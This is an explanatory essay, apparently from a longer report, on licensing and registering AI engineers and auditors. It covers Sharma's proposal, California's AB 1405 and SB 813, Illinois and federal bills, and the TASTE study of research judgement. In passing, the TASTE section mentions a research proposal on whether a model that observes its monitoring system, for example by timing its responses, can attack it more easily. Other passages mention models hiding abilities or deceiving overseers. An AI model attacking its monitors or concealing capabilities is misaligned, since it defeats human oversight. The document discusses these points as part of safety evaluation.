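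The board and professional associations would then write technical and ethical standards. Sharma's model is the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, the American Psychiatric Association's guide to diagnosis. Thousands of experts worked on it for six years, reviewing the research, trying out draft criteria in practice and inviting public comment. She finds existing AI standards and codes of ethics thin by comparison. Her standards would have to be much more specific than those. Her board would also need a much faster process than the manual's, because AI developers could replace their models several times in six years.

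A licence would change an engineer's legal position. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury decides whether the defendant took reasonable care, but in a malpractice case it decides, with the help of expert witnesses, whether she did what competent members of her profession customarily do. American courts have generally refused to apply the malpractice standard to programmers, partly because programmers aren't licensed.

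In *Setting a Higher Bar*, an earlier and shorter version of the proposal, Sharma (2023) argues that the change would help both victims and engineers. Victims could sue over careless work, and if the standards required engineers to record their decisions, victims could more easily find out what went wrong. Engineers who had followed good practice would have a defence even if the result was bad.

Knight and Leveson were much less optimistic about malpractice. They expected juries and insurers to decide what counts as good engineering, and noted that insurance premiums in some professions reached $50,000 a year. Sharma expects employers to pay the premiums, as hospitals often do for their doctors. A large AI company could easily afford this, but a small one might struggle to.

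Colleagues and members of the public, including people who could not bring a lawsuit, could also report an engineer to the board. The board would investigate and, if necessary, hold a hearing. It could fine the engineer, require more training, or suspend or revoke the licence.

### Her answer to the charge of protectionism

Sharma concedes that some American licences, such as those for hair braiders, are hard to defend. She replies that bad examples are not a reason to reject all licensing, and that even its harshest critics accept some licences, particularly where clients cannot judge quality. She also says, citing Vaheesan and Pasquale, that too little evidence supports the general case against licensing.

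She makes that last point too hastily, given the evidence from Farronato and colleagues and from Kleiner and Soltas. Her argument would be stronger if it relied on rare disasters and harm to outsiders, which such studies measure poorly.

She identifies three ways in which a licensed profession may come to protect itself, and proposes safeguards against each:

| Risk | Her example from medicine | Her safeguard |
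|---|---|---|
| The profession lowers its own standard of care | Legislatures wrote guidelines into law, where they went out of date, and limited damages | Congress keeps standards out of statutes and stops insurers from weakening them |
| The board does not enforce the standards | State medical boards lack money and staff | A well-funded board with open procedures, and enforcement by a separate agency such as the FTC |
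| The profession sets needless barriers to entry | Practising doctors control the boards | Lay members, as many non-practising engineers as practising ones, government supervision and antitrust law |

A separate enforcement agency looks like the strongest safeguard, because the engineers who wrote the standards could not also decide to ignore them. Sharma points out that the Securities and Exchange Commission already enforces accounting standards.

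Another of Sharma's safeguards relies on officials to resist the engineers' lobbying, even though she wants engineers to regulate themselves because, she says, officials lack expertise and give in to industry. She also counts on the Supreme Court's decision in the North Carolina dental case, which exposed some state boards to antitrust suits. Her board would be federal, and federal agencies are generally immune from such suits, so Congress would have to provide another check.

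None of her safeguards deals with grandfathering. If everyone now building commercial AI automatically received a licence, the requirement would burden only newcomers and would at first do nothing about the careless engineers who worry her.

Sharma makes a better argument about competition in the 2023 article. She says government licensing of AI companies or products would strengthen the firms that already dominate the market. A licensed engineer could leave one of those firms, start a rival and show investors an independent credential. This is an advantage of licensing engineers rather than companies, though it would be smaller if new firms struggled to afford insurance.

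### Earlier proposals

Mittelstadt made a narrower proposal in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). By then, at least 84 public and private initiatives had published principles for ethical AI, many of them similar to those of medical ethics. Mittelstadt argued that such principles work in medicine because doctors have a duty to put patients first, a long professional history, practical ways of applying their principles, and licences they can lose. AI developers, he argued, had none of these. He suggested starting with licences for developers of high-risk systems, such as facial recognition for the police, and developers of systems for the public sector. This would avoid having to define AI engineering as a whole, but someone would have to decide which systems are high-risk before they were built.

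*The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (Strümke, Slavkovik and Madai, 2021) argues for a profession that would protect developers who refuse to do harmful work. It describes a developer who discovers that a hiring tool discriminates against minorities. Correcting the bias would make the tool perform worse, so her manager ignores her complaint and threatens to replace her. If every developer refused to continue, the company would have to correct the tool. But a developer who refuses alone loses her job, and someone else finishes the work.

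Strümke and colleagues argue for a professional code for AI developers, with medicine as the template. Without one, a developer who refuses unethical work can be replaced by someone willing to do it. They argue that a code would solve this problem because it would bind her replacement too. It would also help companies that fear losing to less scrupulous rivals, since those rivals could not find developers to do the work either.

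Their argument works only if the code covers nearly everyone who could do the job, including people abroad. A code of ethics alone is unlikely to be enough. Hadley cites an experiment in which reading ACM's code made no difference to how students and professional programmers responded to 11 ethical problems. The argument is therefore a case for a licence, or at least a code with serious penalties. Medicine is a mixed precedent, because its professional bodies have punished doctors for joining prepaid health plans as well as for harming patients.

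Labhaoise Ní Fhaoláin, Andrew Hines and Vivek Nallur proposed a different kind of licence in *Statutory Professions in AI Governance and Their Consequences for Explainable AI* (2023). The law would create a profession of "AI Architects", who would be responsible for keeping the risk of harm from an AI system low and accountable if harm occurred. They would also explain the system to the people it affects. Because architects would need to understand a system before approving it, developers would have a reason to make their models easier to interpret.

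This resembles the arrangement in civil engineering, where one licensed person takes responsibility for a design that many others worked on. It would need far fewer licences than Sharma's scheme and would make it clear whom to blame. But nobody can yet fully explain the behaviour of the largest models, so an architect might have to either refuse to approve any of them or approve systems she does not understand. She would also need protection from an employer who could look for another architect more willing to approve its systems.

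### Can a profession come before its standards?

Bryan Choi, another law professor, argued in *Software as a Profession* (2020) that courts could treat software developers as professionals in malpractice cases, but he did not propose a licence. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), he was more doubtful about extending the idea to AI. Sharma reports that he cited the field's youth and lack of agreed standards. For the near future, he preferred strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if she was careful.

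A malpractice standard relies on custom. If most AI developers test their models badly, a developer who tests hers just as badly can argue in her defence that she followed normal practice. That defence would not work under strict liability.

Sharma replies that the lack of standards is a reason to create a profession, because a licensing board would force engineers to agree on some. She argues that no profession began with complete standards, and that early rules forbid the worst practices while later ones become more detailed. She says some people build models without understanding basic statistics, and researchers already know ways to look for bias and to red-team a system, so there is enough knowledge in the field to start.

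The early midwife licences give her some support, since they saved lives while requiring very little. But health officers already knew that dirty hands spread infection. For ordinary AI products, a short list of known mistakes, such as testing a model on the data used to train it, might do similar good. Such a list is harder to write for catastrophic risk, because researchers do not yet agree on how to tell whether a capable model is hiding what it can do. ACM's 1999 objection still applies there, and a licence could give the public false confidence.

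### Should the law blame engineers or their employers?

Mittelstadt himself warned against relying too much on individual developers. Their employers will always constrain them, he wrote, and blaming unethical individuals diverts attention from unethical companies. Large teams build AI systems, so investigators can seldom trace a failure to one person. Hadley agrees that individual developers have too little influence to change how a company works.

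Sharma answers that hospital managers set the budget but cannot order a surgeon to operate unsafely, because she would be committing malpractice. A licensed AI engineer could likewise refuse to skip a safety check, and a company that overruled her would increase its own legal risk. As for large teams, Sharma notes that malpractice law already divides responsibility among the staff of hospitals and law firms.

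The comparison depends on a rule that only licensed people may do the work, which American software has never had. If a surgeon refuses a task, the hospital can't give it to an unlicensed person, but a technology company can do that when an engineer refuses, as long as the industrial exemption applies. If Congress created Sharma's licence and then exempted company employees, as the states did for engineers, the licence would lose most of its effect.

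Even without an exemption, a licence for engineers would not cover decisions made by others. Executives decide when to release a model, how much to spend on testing and whether to compete on speed. An engineer may know that three weeks of testing is too little but have no agreed standard to cite. Strümke and colleagues accept that governments must regulate companies as well, and Sharma calls other regulation and lawsuits necessary but insufficient.

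### The private certificates now on sale

Several private organisations certify people in AI governance, auditing or security. The IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, launched its Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certification in 2024. ISACA, an association for people who audit and manage information systems, added one certification in AI auditing and another in managing AI security in 2025, and has announced one in AI risk. ISC2, which certifies cybersecurity specialists, offers a certificate in AI strategy to people who complete a set of short online courses.

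| Credential | Earlier credential required | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| IAPP: AIGP | None | How AI works, relevant laws and standards, and how to govern its development and use |
| ISACA: Advanced in AI Audit | An established audit credential, such as ISACA's own CISA | Governance and risk, the operation of AI systems, and auditing techniques |
| ISACA: Advanced in AI Security Management | A senior security certification, either ISACA's CISM or ISC2's CISSP | Governance, risk management, and technical controls |
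| ISC2: Building AI Strategy | None | AI basics, ethics, governance and security risks |

The IAPP and ISACA use multiple-choice exams. These can test whether someone knows what a law requires or which questions an auditor should ask, but not whether they can find a dangerous ability in a model. The certificates mainly cover legal compliance, privacy, bias, security and risks to a business. Some of that knowledge would help prevent a catastrophe, but catastrophic risk is not a main subject in any of the syllabuses.

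ISACA's rules also favour people already in auditing and security. An experienced red-teamer without one of the earlier credentials cannot get its AI certifications, although she may know more about how models fail than an auditor who can. This does her little harm as long as employers and the law don't require the certificates.

Knight and Leveson thought that a voluntary certificate could succeed only if most practitioners and employers accepted it, and reported that the industry had largely ignored earlier software certificates. Hadley found limited uptake of two early certificates in ethical AI, from CertNexus and Udemy. Better-known organisations back the newer certificates, and companies that must comply with new AI laws have more reason to want trained staff.

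## What does the law now require of people who audit AI systems?

The private certificates in AI auditing are optional, but from 2029 anyone who sells certain AI audits in California will first have to join a state registry. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026: AB 1405, which creates the registry, and SB 813, under which the state will recognise auditors with expertise in assessing AI risks. Sharma proposed licensing individual engineers, but neither law does this, and neither yet requires anyone to pass an examination.

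### Who will have to register

AB 1405 gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2029 to open the AI Auditor Registry. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), defines a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that an organisation needs for an AI system in order to comply with state law.

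California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 requires large AI developers to publish and follow a safety framework. An outside firm hired to check that a developer is following its framework seems to be doing a covered audit. A firm hired to find out whether the developer's newest model could help someone make a biological weapon may not need to register, because it is testing the model rather than the company's controls. The agency can adopt regulations and will probably have to settle such cases. Until it does, much AI safety evaluation and red-teaming seems to fall outside the law.

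Testing by a developer's own staff also seems to fall outside AB 1405, which defines an auditor as someone who assesses an AI system on behalf of a third party. A similar gap, the industrial exemption, removed most of the demand for a software engineering licence. The gap in AB 1405 matters less, since the point of an outside audit is to get a second opinion.

AB 1405 does not require any company to buy an audit. California legislators wrote independent audit requirements into several earlier AI bills, including the one that became the 2025 transparency act, but none of these requirements had become law by July 2026, according to an analysis for legislators, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). An early version of AB 1405 covered only audits required by state statute, so it would have applied to almost no one at first. The enacted version drops that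 condition and appears to also cover voluntary audits of legal compliance.

### What a registrant must disclose

An auditor that registers must give the agency:

- its business name and contact details
- a list of the California laws under which it conducts audits
- any relevant certifications or accreditations it holds
- a description of itself and its services, in no more than 500 words
- its standard operating procedure, including the standards it applies and the basis for any claim that its methods are accurate, reliable or valid

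The auditor may redact trade secrets from the operating procedure. It has 90 days to report any change that makes the published information materially wrong, and it must show its registration number in advertisements for covered audits. The agency will publish the information with a prominent statement that registration is not an endorsement by the state.

The operating procedure is the most useful item on the list. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, recommended that evaluators who lack agreed standards show their work so that others can evaluate it. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) quotes this advice and credits the bill with following parts of it. An expert could read two firms' procedures and see that one tests a model for a week while the other sends its client a questionnaire. Most customers could not make that judgement,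 and heavy redaction would make it hard for the expert too.

Registrants will also pay an annual fee, which may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. The agency estimated that an earlier version would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025). If a hundred firms registered and their fees had to raise $5 million, each would pay $50,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford this, but a new firm with three employees might not be able to. The enacted version may cost less, and the legislature could pay for part of it from general taxation, but the fee could still be a higher barrier than any of the professional requirements.

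### What an audit report must contain

After a covered audit, the auditor must give the client a signed and dated report. The report must describe the scope of the audit, its results and the evidence for them, and any sensible remedies for the faults the auditor found. It must also state whether the client has followed its own safety rules, and describe the audit's limitations, including any material gaps in the information or access the auditor received.

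An auditor whose client gives her too little time or access must at least record what she could not check. She must also keep the supporting documents for ten years. No personal credential can prevent a client from limiting her time or access.

But the report goes to the client, who need not publish it. A customer, an insurer or a member of the public may never learn what the auditor found. AB 1405 can therefore improve a developer's information about itself without doing much about hidden quality, the main economic argument for regulating auditors.

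The Senate Committee on Governmental Organization's *AB 1405* (2025) warns that lawyers could use audits as evidence when an AI system harms someone, and that auditors might have to testify or even become defendants. That risk gives auditors a reason to be careful that doesn't depend on the registry, but it may also lead them to write reports that make few firm claims.

### The independence rules

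AB 1405 has more detailed rules on independence than on competence. An auditor may not audit a client if they have a financial, business or employment tie that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's objectivity. It may not audit its own work, so a firm that designed a developer's safety controls cannot later assess them. It may not assign anyone who worked for the client in the previous 12 months and had material responsibility there for what is being audited. No individual auditor may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client during the audit.

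Legislators weakened two of these rules before the bill passed. An earlier version barred auditors from working for a client for 12 months after the audit ended. Now an auditor can negotiate a job with the client as soon as the audit ends, and start soon afterwards. The earlier version also barred an audit if the client had employed the auditor in any role during the previous year. The looser rules will make it easier to staff audits, because many people with the relevant skills work for the developers. But an auditor who hopes to work for the client has a reason to be lenient, even if she doesn't mention the job until the audit is over.

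A developer can also choose and pay its auditor, since reasonable payment for an audit does not count as a conflict of interest. If it disliked one firm's report, it could hire another firm the following year. Financial auditors have long worked under this arrangement, and it has not always kept them honest. In its June 2026 proposals for federal legislation, Anthropic suggested using government money or a common fund so that evaluators would not depend financially on any single developer, but California adopted neither option.

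Anyone can report a registered auditor's misconduct to the agency, which may then investigate. The auditor may not stop its employees from making a report, or punish them for it, if they have reasonable cause to think the auditor is breaking the rules. The agency may remove an auditor from the registry for a violation and refer the case to the state's Attorney General, but it must first give the auditor written notice and a chance to correct the violation or contest the removal.

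AB 1405 does not set a specific penalty for selling covered audits without registering, but the Attorney General could probably sue under California's general law against unlawful business practices.

### A competent team, but no definition of competence

Under AB 1405, a registered auditor must make sure that the people it assigns to an audit "collectively possess the knowledge, skills, and abilities" to perform it competently, including any specialised expertise the audit needs. The bill requires no degree, examination, certification or minimum years of experience, though auditors must list any certifications they have.

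Applying this duty to a team makes sense because a single audit might need a security engineer, a statistician and someone who understands the law, and few people are all three. A licence for individuals would either test each of them on the others' subjects or test only what they have in common.

Nobody checks the team before it starts work, so the agency will probably hear about an incompetent audit only if somebody complains. The client sees the report, but may be happy with an audit that missed something. The auditor's own employees are better placed to complain, so the protection for whistleblowers is more important than it looks.

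AB 1405 also requires auditors to comply with any further professional standards the agency adopts, including standards of competence. The agency might use this power to require certain experience, or perhaps an examination, although a court might have to decide whether the power goes that far. If the agency did so, the registry would become close to a licence without another vote in the legislature. Pharmacy changed in a similar way when its accreditor made the PharmD compulsory, but the California agency would have to follow the state's rule-making procedure, which gives the public notice and a chance to comment.

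### Special treatment for accountants

Some of these rules will apply differently to accountants, whom California licenses through its Board of Accountancy. Those who want to conduct covered AI audits must join the registry like everyone else, but AB 1405 deems licensed accountants and accounting firms to satisfy its list of contents for audit reports and all its standards on independence, objectivity and integrity. In return, they must follow the state's accountancy law, the code of conduct of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), and the AICPA's standards for this kind of work. Their reports must still address the subjects that AB 1405 requires.

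That second list includes the duties to field a competent team and to follow any further standards the agency adopts. Suppose that in 2030 the agency requires every audit team to include someone who has passed a practical test in finding planted faults in a model. As AB 1405 is written, an accounting firm that followed its own profession's rules would be treated as meeting that requirement even if it employed no such person.

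The exemption also covers a firm's employees when they act within the scope of its permit. A red-teamer at an accounting firm could therefore be exempt, while an equally skilled one at a specialist AI evaluation firm could not.

Discipline also differs for accountants. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it must notify the Board of Accountancy, which investigates under its own procedures and reports back. AB 1405 is somewhat unclear about whether the agency could still remove that accountant from the registry.

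The favourable reading is that California is reusing a system that already works. Accountants have long had detailed rules on independence and a public body that can punish them. They also have more to lose than a specialist who leaves the registry over misconduct and can no longer sell covered AI audits, because an accountant who loses her licence also loses most of her other work. A second set of rules on the same subject would raise accountants' compliance costs and probably not benefit clients. The AICPA's code also requires competence, so an accountant who audits a system she does not understand is breaking her profession's rules.

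The less favourable reading is that an established profession has won an advantage in a new market. In a 2026 lobbying sheet, *Building Trust in Emerging Systems*, the state's society of certified public accountants (CalCPA) urged legislators to build AI assurance on "the CPA profession's proven assurance framework", which it called "plug-and-play", and to avoid allowing providers without comparable standards and oversight. The Board of Accountancy had criticised an earlier version of AB 1405 in 2025, predicting inconsistency in who could perform the audits and how, and overlapping responsibility for supervising them.

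The exemption does not give accountants a monopoly, because anyone else can still register. Each reading fits a different part of the exemption. Accountants' experience is relevant to independence, evidence and reporting, which are much the same in financial and safety audits. It has little to do with whether a team can tell that a model is concealing an ability. The legislature could have treated accountants as meeting the independence rules while holding them to the same standards of technical competence as everyone else. It is hard to see how exempting them from future competence standards protects the public.

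So far, the clearest legal advantage in California has gone to an older profession that had a licence, a lobbying organisation and a public board before the market for AI audits existed. This complicates the protection hypothesis, which suggests that an entry standard for AI safety would favour people who already work in the field.

### What SB 813 does

The enacted text of SB 813, in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), defines an independent verification organisation (IVO) as an AI auditor that the Government Operations Agency has designated as having "demonstrated expertise" in assessing an AI system's risks and in identifying the measures and methods for doing so. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.

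By 1 January 2028 the agency must publish application requirements and criteria for designation. An applicant will have to describe its qualifications and the benchmarks, technologies and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider at least four things:

- whether the applicant can assess an AI system's risks and identify suitable ways of measuring them
- whether it has staff with enough technical expertise
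- whether it identifies and manages conflicts of interest
- whether it is independent of the companies it assesses

Like AB 1405, the law does not define how much expertise is required. It allows an IVO to accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the result.

The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation. These must cover failures to follow appropriate standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence. Including cybersecurity is sensible because an IVO may hold a developer's most valuable secrets. Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods, any relevant changes in its funding or governance, and any changes to the information in its application.

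Nobody has to hire an IVO to develop, sell or use an AI system in California. IVO status is therefore more like a state certification than a licence, although the holder will usually be an organisation rather than a person.

Some developers might still hire an IVO for protection in court. When someone sues over harm from an AI system, SB 813 makes an audit under a recognised standard relevant but not conclusive evidence. Earlier versions of the bill offered developers much more protection. In 2025 it would have let private bodies certify AI models, and certification was at first to be a defence against claims for injury or damage. Legislators then reduced the defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut, and later removed the presumption.

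That was probably wise. A developer whose certificate protects it from lawsuits has a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier, and a certifier that depends on fees has a reason to be lenient. But without that protection, developers have less reason to use an IVO, and the designation could attract as little interest as the software engineering examination did.

The final text of SB 813 requires the agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, instead of creating the seven-member commission and two tiers of standards proposed in the version heard in July 2026. Under that earlier version, a "minimum compliance standard" would have applied to systems that met state law, and an "advanced safety standard" to systems that went substantially beyond it. IVOs would have assessed the second group.

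### Do the standards exist yet?

The most serious objection to both bills was that California was regulating auditors before anyone had agreed how to audit an AI system. A coalition that included the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade associations TechNet and TechCA called AB 1405 premature, arguing that AI auditing lacked comprehensive standards, enough qualified people and a framework for auditors' conduct. It said audits would therefore be expensive, inconsistent and possibly useless. The coalition preferred to encourage voluntary outside audits or self-assessments first. The Business Software Alliance, another trade association, suggested relying on companies' own impact assessments.

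These groups speak for companies that would be audited, so they have an interest in delay. But computer scientists, who had no such interest, made much the same argument against licensing software engineers in 1999. The coalition also accepted credentials in principle. Its letter on AB 1405 called for "standards-based and standards-bound professionals" with certified expertise, legal consequences for misconduct and a duty of confidentiality. The letter complained, among other things, that the bill demanded too little of auditors.

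The supporters had a reasonable answer. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405* (2025) pointed out that AI audit firms already existed, largely because New York City had created demand for them with a 2021 law requiring audits of automated hiring tools. TechEquity Action, which campaigns on technology and economic inequality, argued that AI auditing needed structure and standards to grow. Oakland Privacy, a citizens' group, thought a public list would help companies that had never bought an audit find a qualified auditor.

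The New York example shows that a legal requirement can create a supply of auditors, but not that their work will be good. The task is also fairly simple, because an auditor of a hiring tool can compare how often it selects men and women, or members of different racial groups. There is no comparable calculation for whether a model would deceive the people who oversee it.

Legislators partly accepted the coalition's point in the final version of AB 1405. Auditors must follow widely recognised industry standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available", so this duty does not apply where none exist. Legislators also postponed the registry's opening from January 2027 to January 2029, a year after the agency must publish its criteria for IVOs. The delay gives the working groups time to identify standards, but the audits that matter most for safety may be the hardest to standardise.

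Supporters of SB 813 included its sponsor, Fathom, as well as Omidyar Network, Children Now and the Alliance for Secure AI. The alliance argued that the lack of reliable standards for who may test advanced AI was becoming harder to defend. The Chamber of Commerce said it would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it. The Chamber doubted that seven commissioners could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. Removing the commission met that objection but left the same work to an agency whose staff may not know these fields any better.

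TechNet opposed SB 813 outright, warning that developers could face conflicting requirements in different states, since Ohio was considering its own proposal for IVOs and Connecticut was considering a pilot programme. This concern about cost is fair, and it applies to auditors too. Having to register separately in ten states would put a small audit firm at a disadvantage against a large one.

After the signing, OpenAI said it would prefer Congress to require independent assessments nationally but called the California laws a step in the right direction, according to CIO Dive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, also saw them as a first step and expected more required audits to follow. If she is right, entry to a much larger market will depend on a registry that now looks like a modest directory.

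### An audit requirement without a licence for auditors

Illinois took the opposite approach to California. In May 2026 its legislature passed SB 315, and by July Governor JB Pritzker had signalled that he would sign it. The bill requires developers that make the most capable models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an outside auditor every year. It creates no registry, licence or entry test for auditors, and requires only that they follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices.

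Illinois relies on disclosure instead. The audit report must name the people involved, describe the methods and disclose any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. State officials can obtain the report, and the developer must publish a summary of the findings. Outsiders can therefore judge the audit itself to some extent, so it matters less whether the auditor holds a credential. But the public sees only the summary, and "generally accepted" standards may not exist for the most difficult tests.

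California regulates the sellers of audits without requiring anyone to buy one, while Illinois requires audits without regulating the sellers. Illinois's approach is more likely to produce audits soon, but California's is more likely to keep out auditors with conflicts of interest. A state could adopt both laws, which are fairly compatible.

### Federal proposals to license auditors

Several federal proposals would make audits compulsory and require the organisations that perform them to be licensed. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would let a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license IVOs, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, and suspend or revoke their licences. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and give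 it unredacted records and access to staff. The center would receive the results and could refer problems to the Attorney General.

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a bill in the House of Representatives, would also license organisations. An applicant would describe its staff's qualifications, which would count in the decision, but the staff would not need licences of their own. The government could revoke a licence if the organisation's methods became obsolete. Congress has not enacted the bill, and it will lapse when the new Congress begins in early January 2027 unless the current one passes it first.

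The rule on obsolete methods improves on most professional licences, since an evaluator's methods may go out of date within a year. But a regulator could be slow to recognise a better method, or could treat an unfamiliar one as obsolete, and so protect the firms whose methods it already knows.

Anthropic's position on licensing evaluators seems to have changed during 2026. Its June framework proposed requiring developers of advanced AI to engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the developer's most capable models and unredacted risk reports, then publish a review stating any disagreement with the developer's main claims. To increase the supply of evaluators, the framework suggested standards, funding and "exploring a licensing system". But *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reported in October that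 evaluators would need no licence under a draft bill Anthropic had since circulated in Congress.

There is a reasonable argument for leaving the licence out, because the field has few experienced evaluators and licensing could delay the first audits or give the work to a handful of approved firms. A published review would also let other experts criticise bad work. But the company proposing the rule is one that evaluators would examine. A developer that can choose any evaluator can choose an undemanding one, and outside experts may lack the access to show that the evaluator missed something. A licence for organisations would at least let the government exclude an evaluator that repeatedly did poor work.

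### Britain's slower route to certification

The British government has considered a credential for individuals but has not created one. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) treats professional certification or registration as a possible way to improve the quality of AI assurance, which includes auditing and other independent checks. It concludes that a certification scheme would first need a voluntary code of ethics and a framework describing the skills that people in the field need. A consortium that includes professional bodies is to develop both.

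This order avoids testing people on knowledge that nobody has agreed on. But a skills framework drafted by existing professional bodies could favour their members, as California's exemption favours accountants. Britain's approach also lets companies hire whomever they like in the meantime.

The laws and proposals compare as follows:

| Law or proposal | Who is covered | Person or organisation | Entry test | Who decides | How status is lost |
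|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 1405 (enacted) | Anyone selling or conducting audits of controls needed to comply with state law | Either | None yet; the agency may add competence standards | Government Operations Agency | Removal for a violation; the Board of Accountancy investigates accountants |
| California SB 813 (enacted) | AI auditors that want recognition as IVOs | Usually an organisation | Application showing expertise, methods and independence | Government Operations Agency | Suspension or termination under procedures due by 2028 |
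| Illinois SB 315 (passed by the legislature) | Auditors of the largest AI developers | Either | None | The developer chooses its auditor | No status to lose |
| Great American AI Act (discussion draft) | Auditors of the largest AI developers | Organisation | Qualifications that the federal center would set | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Suspension or revocation of the licence |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Organisations that want a federal licence to assess AI | Organisation | Application describing staff qualifications | Federal government | Revocation, including for obsolete methods |
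| Anthropic's draft bill (circulated) | Evaluators of AI models | No licence for either | None | No licensing body | No licence to lose |
| UK roadmap (policy) | People who work in AI assurance | Person | Not yet written | Not yet settled; a consortium does the groundwork | Not yet settled |

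## Is AI safety ready for an entry standard, and who would set it?

California's agency may one day add a test of competence for AI auditors, and the federal bills would have officials judge the staff of audit firms. Either way, someone would have to decide what a competent auditor can do and how to check it. That is hard to do fairly if experts disagree about what counts as good work, if the knowledge changes faster than people can learn it, or if the only people able to write the test work for the companies whose products the auditors will examine.

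### Can examiners recognise good work?

*TASTE* (2026) found that experienced researchers often disagree about which AI safety research is worth doing. Baig, Joren and Benton wanted to know whether AI models can judge research proposals, but first they had to find out how well people can.

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and the UK AI Security Institute had written for Anthropic's fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, inferred the questions that might have prompted these proposals. Baig and colleagues added some questions of their own, kept 45, and had the model write 135 new proposals to answer them. One question was how to anticipate attacks that nobody had designed a test for. One of the resulting proposals was to measure whether a model that can observe its monitoring system from the inside, for example by timing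 its responses, can attack the system more easily.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Each proposal went to four of them, who scored it alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores.

Before the discussions, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher agreed only 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone did not raise agreement with researchers outside the conversation, which was 49% afterwards. It rose to 68% only for post-discussion judgements in which people were strongly confident, and these were fewer than one in five.

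To build the final test from the confident judgements, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. They also limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the recorded preferences 77% of the time. A stricter comparison, using only people who had scored both proposals in a pair, gave 83% but covered only 50 pairs.

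Nineteen AI models then took the test. Claude Fable 5 did best with 60%, and the lowest score was about 41%. Each score is uncertain by roughly ten points either way, so only Fable 5 beat chance, and narrowly. Models also tended to change their answers when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order. Fable 5 improved from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, and it reached 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. Baig and colleagues think future models could match people.

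### What this means for a fair examination

If a licensing board used these 92 pairs as its examination, a candidate as good as the researchers behind them would score 77% on average. With a pass mark of 70%, more than nine in ten such candidates would pass, and someone who guessed would have almost no chance. Raising the pass mark to 80% would fail about three-quarters of the competent candidates. This calculation makes the test look slightly more reliable than it is, because it treats the pairs as independent questions when some proposals appear in as many as ten pairs.

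So an examination could be fair if it used only clear cases. On unfiltered pairs, where experts agree only 53% of the time, the board would need about 2,400 questions to reliably tell an expert from someone guessing.

Baig and colleagues also analysed recordings of the discussions and found that 17% of disagreements arose because someone had misread the proposal, and 9% because someone did not know about earlier work. Clearer questions and better-prepared examiners would remove many of these. But 23% came from different expectations, such as about how well a technique would work on new models, and 21% from different views on how much importance, feasibility and novelty should count. A candidate could lose marks for disagreeing with her examiner about how future AI systems will behave, and later turn out to be right.

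Agreement is also a poor substitute for truth. Most doctors in 1800 would have agreed about the benefits of bleeding a patient.

*TASTE* may make the field look more divided than it is. A reader on the forum LessWrong calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes to judge and discuss each proposal, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. The researchers also sometimes judged proposals outside their specialities. Baig and colleagues recommend dividing reviews by narrower areas of expertise. A licensing board could do the same, though it might struggle to find several independent examiners for each area.

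A real selection process has had similar trouble. In 2026 the MATS fellowship tested the research judgement of 393 applicants by asking them to evaluate an imaginary research direction. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* compares their scores with the mentors' later choices. When an applicant on a mentor's ranked list was compared with one who was on no list, the ranked applicant had the higher test score 63% of the time. Mentors ranked 47% of the applicants in the test's top band and 12% of those in the bottom band.

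This is a modest result, but the applicants had already passed two rounds of screening, and differences within a strong group are harder to predict. The mentors' choices are also only a stand-in for competence. MATS would learn more by checking whether high scorers later did better research.

### What medical examiners had by 1910

Medical reformers could build on laboratory science. In 1882 Robert Koch identified the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. New York's health department began testing throat swabs for diphtheria in the 1890s, and a blood test for syphilis followed in 1906. An examiner could hand a candidate a slide of sputum and ask whether it contained tuberculosis bacteria. The examiner knew the answer, and a colleague with a microscope would have agreed.

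A licensing board could fail a candidate for being unable to use a microscope, even though doctors still disagreed about treatment and many of their remedies did nothing.

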